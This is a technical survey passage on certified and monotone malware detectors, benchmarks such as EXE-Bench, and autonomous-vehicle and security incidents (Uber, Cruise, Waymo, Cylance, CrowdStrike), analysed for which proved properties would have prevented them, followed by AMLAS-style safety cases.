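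Some edits lower one feature and raise another. For example, replacing a system function with an equivalent one lowers the count of the first and raises the count of the second. Their sum stays the same, so a monotone classifier can safely use it. Gimenez and colleagues built a network called ERDALT that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. With EMBER's features, it had a ranking score of 93.0% and resisted 96.0% of the attacks. Its robustness is guaranteed only if the training examples include every change the attacker can cause, so in practice it is shown by testing rather than proved.

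### The first monotone detectors and their cost

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, trained monotone boosted trees on data from more than a million Windows programs. They assessed how easily an attacker could change the features in each of 13 categories, and in which direction, then kept all or part of eight categories. They removed names and addresses that malware authors can change at will. They kept imports because malware usually needs the functions it imports. Some of the remaining features, such as the files a program opens, came from running the program in a sandbox, so the detector was not purely static.

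The detector caught 62% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Incer and colleagues put the drop compared with an unrestricted classifier at about 13%. Some of this loss is unavoidable because a monotone detector cannot use evidence that a file is harmless. If a malicious program and a legitimate administration tool have the same suspicious features, and only the tool's additional harmless features distinguish them, the detector has to flag both or neither.

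Microsoft began using monotone models in late 2018 in the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus. The company confirms that these models detect less malware overall than ordinary ones, so it runs both. By Microsoft's count, one of the monotone models protects about 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else catches.

Running both kinds of model can preserve the guarantee only if the product blocks every file that the monotone model flags. Microsoft feeds the verdicts of all its models into another model that makes the final decision. If that model can override the monotone one, an attacker may still evade detection by adding harmless content that leads the other models to classify the file as clean.

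### MalSets

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, present MalSets, a monotone detector for Android apps that they say largely avoids this drawback. Its features are text strings, such as the names of the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. Most detectors of this kind keep a fixed list of features from the training data and ignore everything else. In the paper's data, a list of 10,000 features covered only about 28% of a typical app's strings, and 85% of the distinct strings in the test period did not occur in the training year.

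MalSets processes every string in three steps:

1. A general-purpose language model, which MalSets does not retrain, turns each string into 3,072 numbers.
2. A small neural network turns those into 200 numbers, none of them negative. It can learn to give a high number to a suspicious permission and zeros to a harmless one.
3. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets takes the highest number that any of the app's strings produced. It then adds up these maxima with weights that are never negative.

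Adding a string can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the malware score cannot fall as long as the last step has no negative weights. Ordinary networks for these features add up the contributions of all strings instead, which lets harmless strings cancel out suspicious ones. When Herzog and colleagues allowed negative weights in the last step, their strongest attack got 96.5% of the malware the detector would otherwise have caught past it, because the attack could lower the score by raising maximums with negative weights.

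Herzog and colleagues evaluated MalSets using 224,965 apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained it on apps from 2021 and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month, they updated every detector with the correct labels for the 400 apps it had classified with the least confidence. The five attacks inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious one. The weakest attack chose pieces at random, and the strongest used full knowledge of the detector. The researchers calculated the results from the recorded effects of each piece on the features, without rebuilding the apps.

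The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100.

| Detector | F1 without attack | F1 under the strongest attack | Detected malware that then evades |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets with negative weights allowed | 48.1 | 2.3 | 96.5% |
| DRMD, the best earlier detector | 43.6 | 0.0 | 100% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 0% |
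| DeepDrebin, an ordinary network | 37.5 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 23.9 | 0% |
| Monotone linear model | 23.6 | 23.6 | 0% |
| Monotone version of DeepDrebin | 13.1 | 13.1 | 0% |

MalSets is clearly the best monotone detector here, and without an attack it also beat ten of the twelve earlier detectors. But its F1 is 20% lower than that of its unrestricted version, almost as large a drop as the simple linear model's, which was about 23%. MalSets does well mainly because its unrestricted version is a better detector to begin with. The language model is not essential, since a monotone version with a fixed list of 100,000 features and no language model reached 40.5, although its confidence scores were a less reliable guide to its errors.

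A longer list of features helps any monotone detector because it makes a harmless app less likely to have every feature of a malicious one. When a harmless app does, the detector must score it at least as high as the malicious app. According to Herzog and colleagues, this problem affects 32% of the malware when the detector uses only 10,000 features, but 3% when it uses every string.

An F1 score of 38.4 is low. It could mean, for example, that the detector catches 38% of the malware and 38% of its alarms are correct. The guarantee applies only to malware the detector already catches.

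The advantage over unrestricted detectors also shrinks if analysts keep labelling the attacked apps and retraining the detector. In that experiment, the version with negative weights recovered to an F1 of 36.7, close to MalSets' 38.4. Its F1 reached only 30.3 when the attacker changed the apps further, so that the detector misclassified them with too high a confidence to send them to analysts. A company that expects to notice most attacks soon after they begin therefore gains less from the guarantee than one whose attackers can stay unnoticed.

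### Removal and obfuscation

Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation from their guarantee, though they acknowledge that attackers can do both. An obfuscated program does the same work in a form that hides its purpose from a static detector. Packing, for example, compresses or encrypts a program and restores it only when it runs. This removes suspicious strings from the file and lowers the feature values, so the proof no longer applies. A detector can treat signs of packing as suspicious, as Incer and colleagues' does, but many legitimate programs are packed too.

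The remaining protection depends on the attacker. Gimenez and colleagues point out that removing an import usually requires the source code, which the malware's author has but a criminal who rents ready-made malware may not. Removing an import is also riskier than adding one, because any realistic edit must keep the program working, one of the conditions Pierazzi and colleagues set.

The assumptions about what an attacker can add may also be wrong. Incer and colleagues kept digital signatures as a feature because a malware author would find it hard to get a trusted one. Microsoft reports that attackers have obtained trusted certificates by posing as legitimate businesses, and that the ransomware LockerGoga carried such a signature. If a trusted signature lowers a detector's score, an attacker who obtains one can get around the guarantee even if the proof is correct. Microsoft's monotone models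 ignore signatures for this reason.

### Properties for features that can change both ways

Monotonicity doesn't help with a feature that an attacker can set to any value. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) defined further properties for such features in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*. Like monotonicity, these properties are global, meaning they must hold for every possible input, whereas local robustness concerns only inputs close to a given one. A global property therefore still holds when new malware looks nothing like the test data.

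One of these properties, stability, limits how much a single feature can change the score. Suppose the classifier calls an input malicious when its score is zero or more, and one feature can change the score by at most 1.5. An input with a score of 2 is then still classified as malicious whatever value the attacker gives that feature. Another property, high confidence, covers all the features that are easy for an attacker to change. For example, if the classifier is at least 98% sure that an input is malicious, no change to those features may make it classify the input as benign. The classifier can still use those features when it is less sure, so it loses less accuracy than if it ignored them.

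Chen and colleagues obtain these properties by alternating between training and verification. In their example, a classifier looks for websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such sites often run several background tasks, so more tasks should never lower the score. The verifier finds a counterexample in which a site scores lower with three tasks than with one. The training program adds the requirement that the three-task version must not score lower, adjusts the classifier, and runs the verifier again. The process stops when the verifier proves the property.

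They trained a detector of Twitter spam accounts that satisfies five global properties. Compared with unrestricted boosted trees, it found 5.4% fewer spam accounts, and its false-alarm rate was 0.1% higher. This loss in performance is modest, but the classifier is a set of logical rules, which are easier to verify than a neural network, and none of their three data sets contains malware files.

Several of the same researchers had already worked on malicious PDF files. A PDF is a tree of parts such as pages, fonts and scripts, and *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) proposes measuring the distance between two PDFs by comparing their trees instead of lists of features. The guarantees cover only small distances because larger ones would make the classifier flag too many harmless documents. A monotone classifier's guarantee, by contrast, covers any number of additions.

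### Voting on thinned copies of a file

Smoothing works directly on a file's bytes, so it doesn't need a list of features whose values are hard to lower. RS-Del, which Huang, Marchant and colleagues published in 2023, makes many copies of a file and randomly deletes bytes from each. A neural network classifies every copy, and RS-Del returns the majority classification.

Suppose each byte has a 99.5% chance of deletion, and 98% of the copies get the answer "malicious". An attacker then inserts, deletes or replaces r bytes. A copy of the new file can differ from a copy of the old one only if at least one edited byte survives the thinning. The chance that none survives is 0.995ʳ, so the share of votes for "malicious" can fall by at most 1 − 0.995ʳ. The verdict is safe as long as

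0.98 − (1 − 0.995ʳ) > 0.5.

This guarantee holds for up to 130 edits anywhere in the file. The file therefore has a certified radius of 130 in edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one file into another. An inserted byte counts as one edit even though it shifts everything after it.

The drawback is that the network has to recognise malware from one byte in 200. If the method deleted only 90% of the bytes, the certificate would cover just 6 edits with the same vote. One common type of attack inserts 4,096 bytes, and to cover that, the method would have to delete all but about 170 bytes of a one-megabyte file. The certificate is therefore useful against small edits but not against an attacker who adds a few kilobytes.

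No one can classify every possible thinned copy, so the 98% has to be estimated from a sample. If the detector classifies all 100 copies in a sample as malicious, the true share is above 97% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The 95% is the confidence in this estimate, not the share of attacks that fail. All edits within the radius fail if the estimate is right, but an attacker may find one that works every time if it is wrong.

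Developers can also smooth extracted features by classifying noisy copies of them and taking a vote. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and one class gets 99% of the votes, the certificate covers any change to the features with a Euclidean length of up to 2.33σ. Switching one yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1 is a change of length 1, so covering it requires a σ of at least 0.43, and this much noise makes zeros and ones hard to tell apart. The certificate is statistical in the same way as RS-Del's. It covers changes to the features rather than edits to the file, so adding one import that changes several features may exceed the limit.

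### Voting on chunks

A method that needs less computation cuts the file into chunks, has the network classify each one separately, and takes the majority vote. Saha, Wang and colleagues introduced one such detector, DRSM, in 2024. Suppose a file has 12 chunks and the vote is 10 to 2 for "malicious". An attacker who overwrites bytes in three chunks can change at most three votes, so the result is at worst 7 to 5 and the verdict stands. Overwriting bytes in four chunks could produce a tie.

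This guarantee involves no sampling or probability. It covers any edits confined to three chunks, even if they rewrite all three, which is a quarter of the file. It does not cover changes to four bytes that are each in a different chunk.

Inserting bytes moves the chunk boundaries. If an attacker inserts one byte near the start, the last byte of the first chunk moves into the second, the last byte of the second moves into the third, and so on. All 12 chunks may change, so the 10-to-2 vote no longer provides any guarantee. Guarding against this requires a certificate that covers insertions, such as RS-Del's.

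A guarantee against appended bytes is easier to give if the chunks have a fixed size, because the existing full chunks don't change and the new ones only add votes. Suppose the 12 original chunks vote 10 to 2 for "malicious". If the last chunk was full, the attacker can add seven chunks that all vote "benign" and the file is still classified as malicious, by 10 to 9. If the last chunk was only partly full, its vote could change too, so the guarantee covers that change and five new chunks, which would make the vote 9 to 8. A detector that always cuts a file into 12 equal parts lacks this guarantee, because a longer file moves every boundary.

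### Thirty detectors compared

*EXE-Bench* tests whether such detectors would be good enough for everyday use. The benchmark includes 30 Windows malware detectors. Four are networks that read raw bytes, and 24 are smoothed versions of those networks, six for each. The other two are an image-based network and boosted trees that use EMBER's features. All 30 were trained on the same collection of about 750,000 files from 2017 or earlier.

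Each detector gets four marks between 0 and 1, and the overall score is their average:

- **Accuracy** is the F1 score on test files from the same collection.
- **Ageing** is the average F1 score on 125,921 files dated 2019 to 2022. It measures how well a detector copes with concept drift, the change over time in the files it meets.
- **Attack resistance** is the share of altered malicious files that the detector still catches, averaged over attacks of different sizes.
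- **Speed** is e⁻ᵗ, where t is the average time in seconds to classify a file without a graphics processor.

| Detector | Overall | Accuracy | Ageing | Attack resistance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with EMBER features | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BBDnn, a network that reads the first 100 KB | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| BBDnn with fixed-size chunks | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
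| BBDnn with a fixed number of chunks | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| MalConv, a network that reads the first 2 MB | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| MalConv with a fixed number of chunks | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Image-based network | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| BBDnn with random deletion (RS-Del) | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| MalConv with random deletion (RS-Del) | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

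The boosted trees score highest, at 0.86, although they have no certificate. The best detector with a certificate, BBDnn with fixed-size chunks, scores 0.80. MalConv has an accuracy of 0.99 but an attack resistance of 0.18, so a good test score is a poor guide to how well a detector resists attacks.

Random deletion ranks low mainly because it is slow. The network has to classify 100 copies of each file, which takes about three seconds (a speed mark of 0.05), compared with 0.14 seconds for the boosted trees. If the overall score left out speed, BBDnn with random deletion would rise from 22nd place to 4th. It might therefore suit a company that checks a few important files thoroughly, but not a laptop that scans every file it opens.

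Besides the header and content-shifting attacks that broke the image-based network, the researchers used attacks that add material from harmless programs. They ran all the attacks only against the detectors without smoothing, because attacking the smoothed ones would have taken too much computing time, and then tested the resulting files on all 30 detectors. This gave the smoothed detectors an advantage, since attacks aimed at them would probably have worked better. Even so, every smoothed version of BBDnn resisted the attacks less well than BBDnn itself.

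This does not contradict the certificates, because the attack-resistance mark averages over attacks of up to several megabytes, and edits of a hundred bytes hardly affect it. Most of the attacks are far larger than the certificates allow. Chunk voting is particularly weak against them because material from a harmless program can fill whole chunks, which then count as "benign" votes. BBDnn probably benefits from reading only the first 100 KB, since much of the added material comes later in the file, but it would also miss any malicious code there.

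*EXE-Bench* also leaves out certified accuracy, which would have required about 4,000 copies of each file for random deletion. A buyer can use the benchmark to compare the detectors' performance, but not to see how many of their verdicts come with a useful guarantee.

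## Accidents and failures that the proved properties did not cover

Accidents and attacks that have already happened are a good test of which properties are worth proving. Most of the systems in the cases below are far too large for today's verifiers, so the test is hypothetical. Suppose someone had proved one of the usual properties, such as that a network still recognises a pedestrian after small changes to the image. In most of these cases the harm would have happened anyway, for one of four reasons:

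- The property was not the one that mattered: the network could satisfy it and the harm would still follow.
- The event lay outside the proved set: the property was right, but the proof did not cover the input that caused the harm.
- The fault lay in another component: other software or a person caused the harm, and a correct answer from the network would not have been enough to prevent it.
- The world had changed: the set described the inputs well when engineers wrote it, but no longer does.

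### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data. (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not assign blame.)

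The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 m away and travelling at 44 mph. A car needs about 38 m to stop from that speed, with a delay of half a second and Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s², so it could have stopped if it had started braking about two seconds before the impact.

The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate where she was going and usually treated her as standing still. A proof that the label stays the same would probably not have saved her, because even when the label briefly stayed the same, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would keep to its lane and predicted that she would pass beside the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that the design did not account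 for jaywalkers.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the permitted braking could not prevent a collision. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph if the brakes had taken full effect at once. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would have been about 35 mph.

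The property that mattered was one of tracking and planning. If an object's successive positions approach the car's path, the car must brake in time, whatever the object's label. Engineers can write this in terms of positions and speeds, without mentioning pixels. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

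The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. She was looking at her phone, and would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road. The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it.

### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and about a twentieth of a second later began to pull over, dragging her roughly 20 feet. Cruise explains in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and so pulled the car over instead of keeping it where it was.

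Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash, found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the other car hit her, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). A proof that the network detects pedestrians ahead would therefore not have prevented the taxi from dragging her. The relevant property was that the car stays still after a collision until someone has checked that nobody is underneath. However, a car that does this after every minor bump blocks traffic and may cause another crash.

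Road testing was unlikely to expose this hazard. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one. Engineers could have found the problem with much less effort by asking what the pull-over manoeuvre does if a person is under the car.

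Sources disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses Exponent's timeline to argue that 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, its predicted paths for the other car and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider that two other road users might collide.

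Koopman also points out that the taxi could have avoided her without any prediction. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, 6.6 m ahead, while it was doing 18.4 mph. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs 4.2 m to stop from that speed, so the brakes had a little over a quarter of a second to take hold. Instead, the taxi sped up slightly and then slowed by only 0.5 mph before it hit her, which Cruise's report describes as aggressive braking.

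The investigators identified no hardware or software failure, so this was the kind of harm without a fault that ISO 21448 covers.

### Stopping for a school bus and then driving on

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars have a rule against holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users will do. Using these predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way, and the car moved off.

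The rule had been in earlier versions of the software without causing this behaviour. Engineers who checked the rule and the new prediction method separately might have found nothing wrong with either. They needed to check the two together to see whether a car that has stopped for a school bus stays stopped until the bus withdraws its signals. Waymo would have had to check this property again after every release.

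Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and of no collisions. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week that autumn, according to NHTSA, so the police issued roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. A failure that rare hardly affects an average over all driving, but that average includes many miles driven with no school bus nearby.

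Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, but one of its cars passed a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car first stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. A proof about the car's networks could not have covered the assistant's answer.

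In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix had worked, because most of the recorded violations had happened after it. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the January incident, so it is too early to say whether Waymo's 2025 explanation applies to the later cases.

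### Closed lanes on the freeway

On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into a section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, that was closed for roadworks. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", the most serious regulatory action against the company that year. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo says that the incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

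Waymo had already tried to fix this in June, when it recalled nearly 3,900 cars after similar incidents in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The recall report described more than a dozen incursions, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

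The recall filing quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a reposted news article, attributes the November incidents to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". If the cars failed to recognise the zone, the event lay outside any set of images that engineers could have specified, because road crews arrange cones, signs and lorries differently at every site. If the cars recognised the zone but prioritised avoiding something else, the fault was in the planning software, and engineers could fairly easily state a property to cover it. It is not public which of the two explains the incidents.

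Freedom Bunker also reports that seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day, 18 May. The cars in a fleet run much the same software, so a situation that misleads one car is likely to mislead others. The rule of three treats miles as independent trials and so does not account for these shared failures. Waymo cites a record of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but a fleet could well have such a record and still have a dangerous weakness at roadworks.

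A smaller recall in May 2026 had a clearer cause. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. A proof that the network detects floods would not have prevented this, because the failure came after detection. As an interim remedy, Waymo updated its maps and tightened its weather limits.

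Investigators have to establish what happened in an accident before anyone can attribute it to a gap in the proved properties. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests that the self-driving software was not to blame, according to the Associated Press article *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

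### Patterns on traffic signs

Attackers can put printed patterns on or near a traffic sign so that a car misses it, or detects a sign that isn't there. Most research on these attacks used networks built by academics. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on commercially available cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most did not carry over from one system to another, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier work had suggested.

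Wang and colleagues think the main reason is that many commercial systems, once they have recognised a sign, remember it until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to fool the network in every frame. Suppose an attack works in 95% of frames and the camera records 60 frames on the approach. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding the sign in all of them would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

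The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to report a false sign. If one mistaken frame is enough, an attack that works in 5% of frames would succeed on about 95% of approaches. Both figures are too extreme because real frames are not independent.

The verification contest's traffic-sign properties would not cover sticker attacks, because the properties allow only small changes in brightness, while a sticker completely changes a few pixels.

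### Harmless text added to malware

In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to evade the antivirus product of Cylance, a company known for relying on machine learning. Skylight added text from a popular video game to malicious files. The files still worked, and Cylance's classifier rated most of those tested as harmless.

Cylance, which BlackBerry had recently bought, said that the bypass was not universal and affected one component of the product in certain circumstances. It also changed the product. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, listed the bypass as a vulnerability. This is one precedent for treating a reliable evasion as a vulnerability, and regulators could interpret the EU's Cyber Resilience Act the same way.

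Herzog and colleagues trace the idea to work from more than twenty years ago, in which Lowd and Meek got spam past filters by adding words typical of legitimate email. Other researchers later added content to malicious PDF files and reduced a detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. Another team used the same approach against the phishing detector then built into Google Chrome.

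Local robustness would have given little protection, because the added text moves a file's features much further than the distances within which researchers have proved robustness. A monotone classifier on suitable features would have prevented this kind of attack. But Skylight attributed the weakness partly to a mechanism that Cylance had added to stop false alarms on certain legitimate programs. If such a mechanism can overrule the classifier, monotonicity has to hold for the product's final verdict.

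### An update that crashed millions of computers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file of new detection rules that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Neither a classifier error nor an attacker caused the crashes.

CrowdStrike found that the new rules used 21 values, but the program that applied them received only 20. When the program tried to read the twenty-first, it read memory beyond the end of the list. The program runs in the core of Windows, where such an error stops the whole computer. Earlier rules of the same type had accepted any twenty-first value, so the program never had to read it and the tests found no problem. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again at every restart, and people had to repair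 them by hand.

This failure would not have happened if the program never read past the end of the list it received. Engineers have been proving this kind of property for ordinary code for decades, since long before anyone tried to verify neural networks. A company that verified only its classifier would have left this hazard in place. The case also shows that protective software can do more damage in one morning than much of the malware it is meant to stop.

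### Next year's files

Malware detectors also become less accurate over time, because both malicious and harmless programs change. Researchers long overlooked this because they split their data at random. If a new family of malware appears in June, a random split puts some of its files in the training set and others in the test set, so the detector has already trained on samples of the family it is supposed to discover.

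*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) sets three conditions for a realistic test. Every training file must be older than every test file, the malicious and harmless files must come from the same period, and the test set must contain a realistic share of malware. The researchers applied these conditions to about 129,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, roughly a tenth of them malicious. Well-known detectors that had looked excellent when apps were split randomly into training and test sets did much worse, and their performance declined as the apps got newer.

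Newer detectors still get worse over time. In *EXE-Bench*, the boosted trees' score dropped from 0.99 to 0.78. But counting new strings can overstate how fast the inputs change. In the Android data that Herzog and colleagues used for MalSets, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period were new since the training year, yet the fixed list still covered 27% of a typical app's strings, down from 28%.

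Both figures can be right because the first counts each string once, however many apps contain it. Suppose 1,000 new apps each have 100 strings, of which 90 come from a shared pool of 1,000 old strings and 10 are unique to the app. The apps then contain 10,000 new strings and at most 1,000 old ones, so more than 90% of the distinct strings are new, although only 10% of the strings in each app are. Web addresses and developers' names for parts of their apps can account for many such strings. The 85% therefore measures the share of distinct strings that a fixed list cannot include. Only tests in date order can measure how much detection suffers.

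A proof about a malware detector remains true as new files appear, but it becomes less useful. A local robustness proof for an app from 2021 does not cover a new app from 2024. A monotone detector's guarantee still applies to every new file it flags, but not to a new malware family that it misses. Retraining can restore the detection rate, but the retrained network needs new proofs.

### The cases by gap

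| Case | Cause | Gap | Evidence that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Tracking and braking software failed to respond in time; the NTSB's probable cause is the distracted safety driver | Another component | Simulated crossings away from crosswalks, with labels that change |
| Cruise, 2023: dragging | Software mistook the impact for a side collision and pulled over | Not the property that mattered | Hazard analysis of what the car does after a collision |
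| Cruise, 2023: first impact | Disputed: unpredictable according to Exponent, avoidable by earlier braking according to Koopman | Another component, if Koopman is right | Measured reaction times to people entering the lane |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | A new prediction method triggered an old rule against blocking priority vehicles, according to Waymo | Another component | A check of the "stay stopped" property after each release |
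| Waymo and a school bus, January 2026 | Remote assistant gave a wrong answer; NTSB investigation still open | Another component (a person) | Tests of remote assistants on recorded bus encounters |
| Waymo and freeway roadworks, 2026 | Unsettled: cars did not recognise the zone, or gave priority to other hazards | Outside the proved set, or another component | Closed-track trials with many layouts of cones and signs |
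| Waymo and flooded roads, 2026 | Cars detected the water but did not always stop | Not the property that mattered | Simulated floods on fast roads, judged by whether the car stops |
| Tesla, Texas, 2026 | Driver pressed the accelerator fully, according to investigators | Another component (a person), if confirmed | Pedal data from the car |
| Patterns on traffic signs | Printed patterns hid signs or created false ones | Outside the proved set | Attacks on the complete car, not only on its network |
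| Cylance, 2019 | Added text outweighed signs of malice; the extent is disputed | Outside the proved set | Attacks that add content, run against the complete product |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Program read past the end of a list | Another component | A memory-safety proof, or one test that used the twenty-first value |
| Ageing of Android detectors | Apps and malware changed after training | The world had changed | Tests in date order |

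## Covering what was not proved, before and after release

Proofs about a network's outputs would have prevented few of the known accidents and attacks, so developers need other evidence for everything the proofs don't cover. They combine this evidence in a safety case. After release, they have to rely on monitors, fallbacks and field data to deal with errors in the safety case.

### Building the argument with AMLAS

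The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes a University of York method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component during its development. Developers decide what the case must cover, turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements on the network, collect suitable data, train the network, verify it, and install it in the vehicle for further tests. Each of these six stages produces part of the safety argument. If verification shows that the network misses pedestrians at dusk, the developers may have to collect more data, retrain, or change the requirements.

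Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS for their emergency braking system, SMIRK. AMLAS requires 34 pieces of evidence, and the resulting safety case was large even though SMIRK operates in very limited conditions. AMLAS accepts either tests or formal proofs at the verification stage, but they used only tests because they consider testing much more mature for networks like theirs.

The table shows a simplified part of a case for a car that drives at up to 50 km/h in clear daylight. The overall claim is that the car stops for any pedestrian in its path. The argument is that the car needs 27 m to stop, including the distance it travels during the three frames needed to confirm a detection, and that its network detects pedestrians at least that far away.

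| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car that detects a pedestrian at 27 m stops in time | Calculation and track tests | The car brakes at 6 m/s² after half a second | A road still wet after rain, where braking at 4 m/s² takes 35 m |
| The network detects at least 999 in 1,000 pedestrians by then | 3,000 test approaches without a late detection (95% confidence) | The tests resemble the roads the car will use | A group missing from the tests, such as wheelchair users |
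| Changes in brightness do not cause misses | Proof for 2,000 photographs | The photographs are typical, and the car runs exactly the verified network | A shadow that darkens only part of the image, or a retrained network |
| The car slows down when its images are unlike the training data | Measured error rates of a monitor | Images the network gets wrong look unfamiliar | A missed pedestrian in an ordinary-looking scene |

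The proof supports only one row. Nobody knows what share of encounters the 2,000 altered photographs represent, and it is probably close to zero. If the proof ruled out misses in a known share of encounters, an assessor could combine it with test results. For example, if the network misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 wherever the proof does not apply, a proof that covered 30% of encounters would lower the overall limit to 0.7 in 1,000, and reaching one in 10,000 would take 90% coverage. Because the share is unknown, the assessor should treat the proof as evidence about brightness, one possible cause of misses, and not as a reduction in the overall miss rate.

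For a monotone malware detector, the overall claim could be that an attacker cannot get malware it already detects past the product just by adding content.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score never falls when a feature rises | Proof from the classifier's structure | The product uses the verified weights | An update that introduces a negative weight |
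| Adding content never lowers a feature | Review of the feature extractor, and tests on altered files | The attacker only adds content | Packing, or an extractor that stops reading after a fixed number of bytes |
| The product blocks every file the classifier flags | Code review and tests of the whole product | No other component can overrule the classifier | An exception for files that resemble a trusted program |
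| The classifier flags most current malware | Tests in date order | Next month's malware resembles this month's | A new malware family |

Here the proof is essential, because no test could cover every possible addition. The guarantee would protect very little without the last row, though that row is not part of the argument. AMLAS was written for autonomous systems, and SMIRK's safety case, like ISO 21448, leaves out deliberate attacks. But attackers will look for whatever defeats each claim in a malware detector's safety case.

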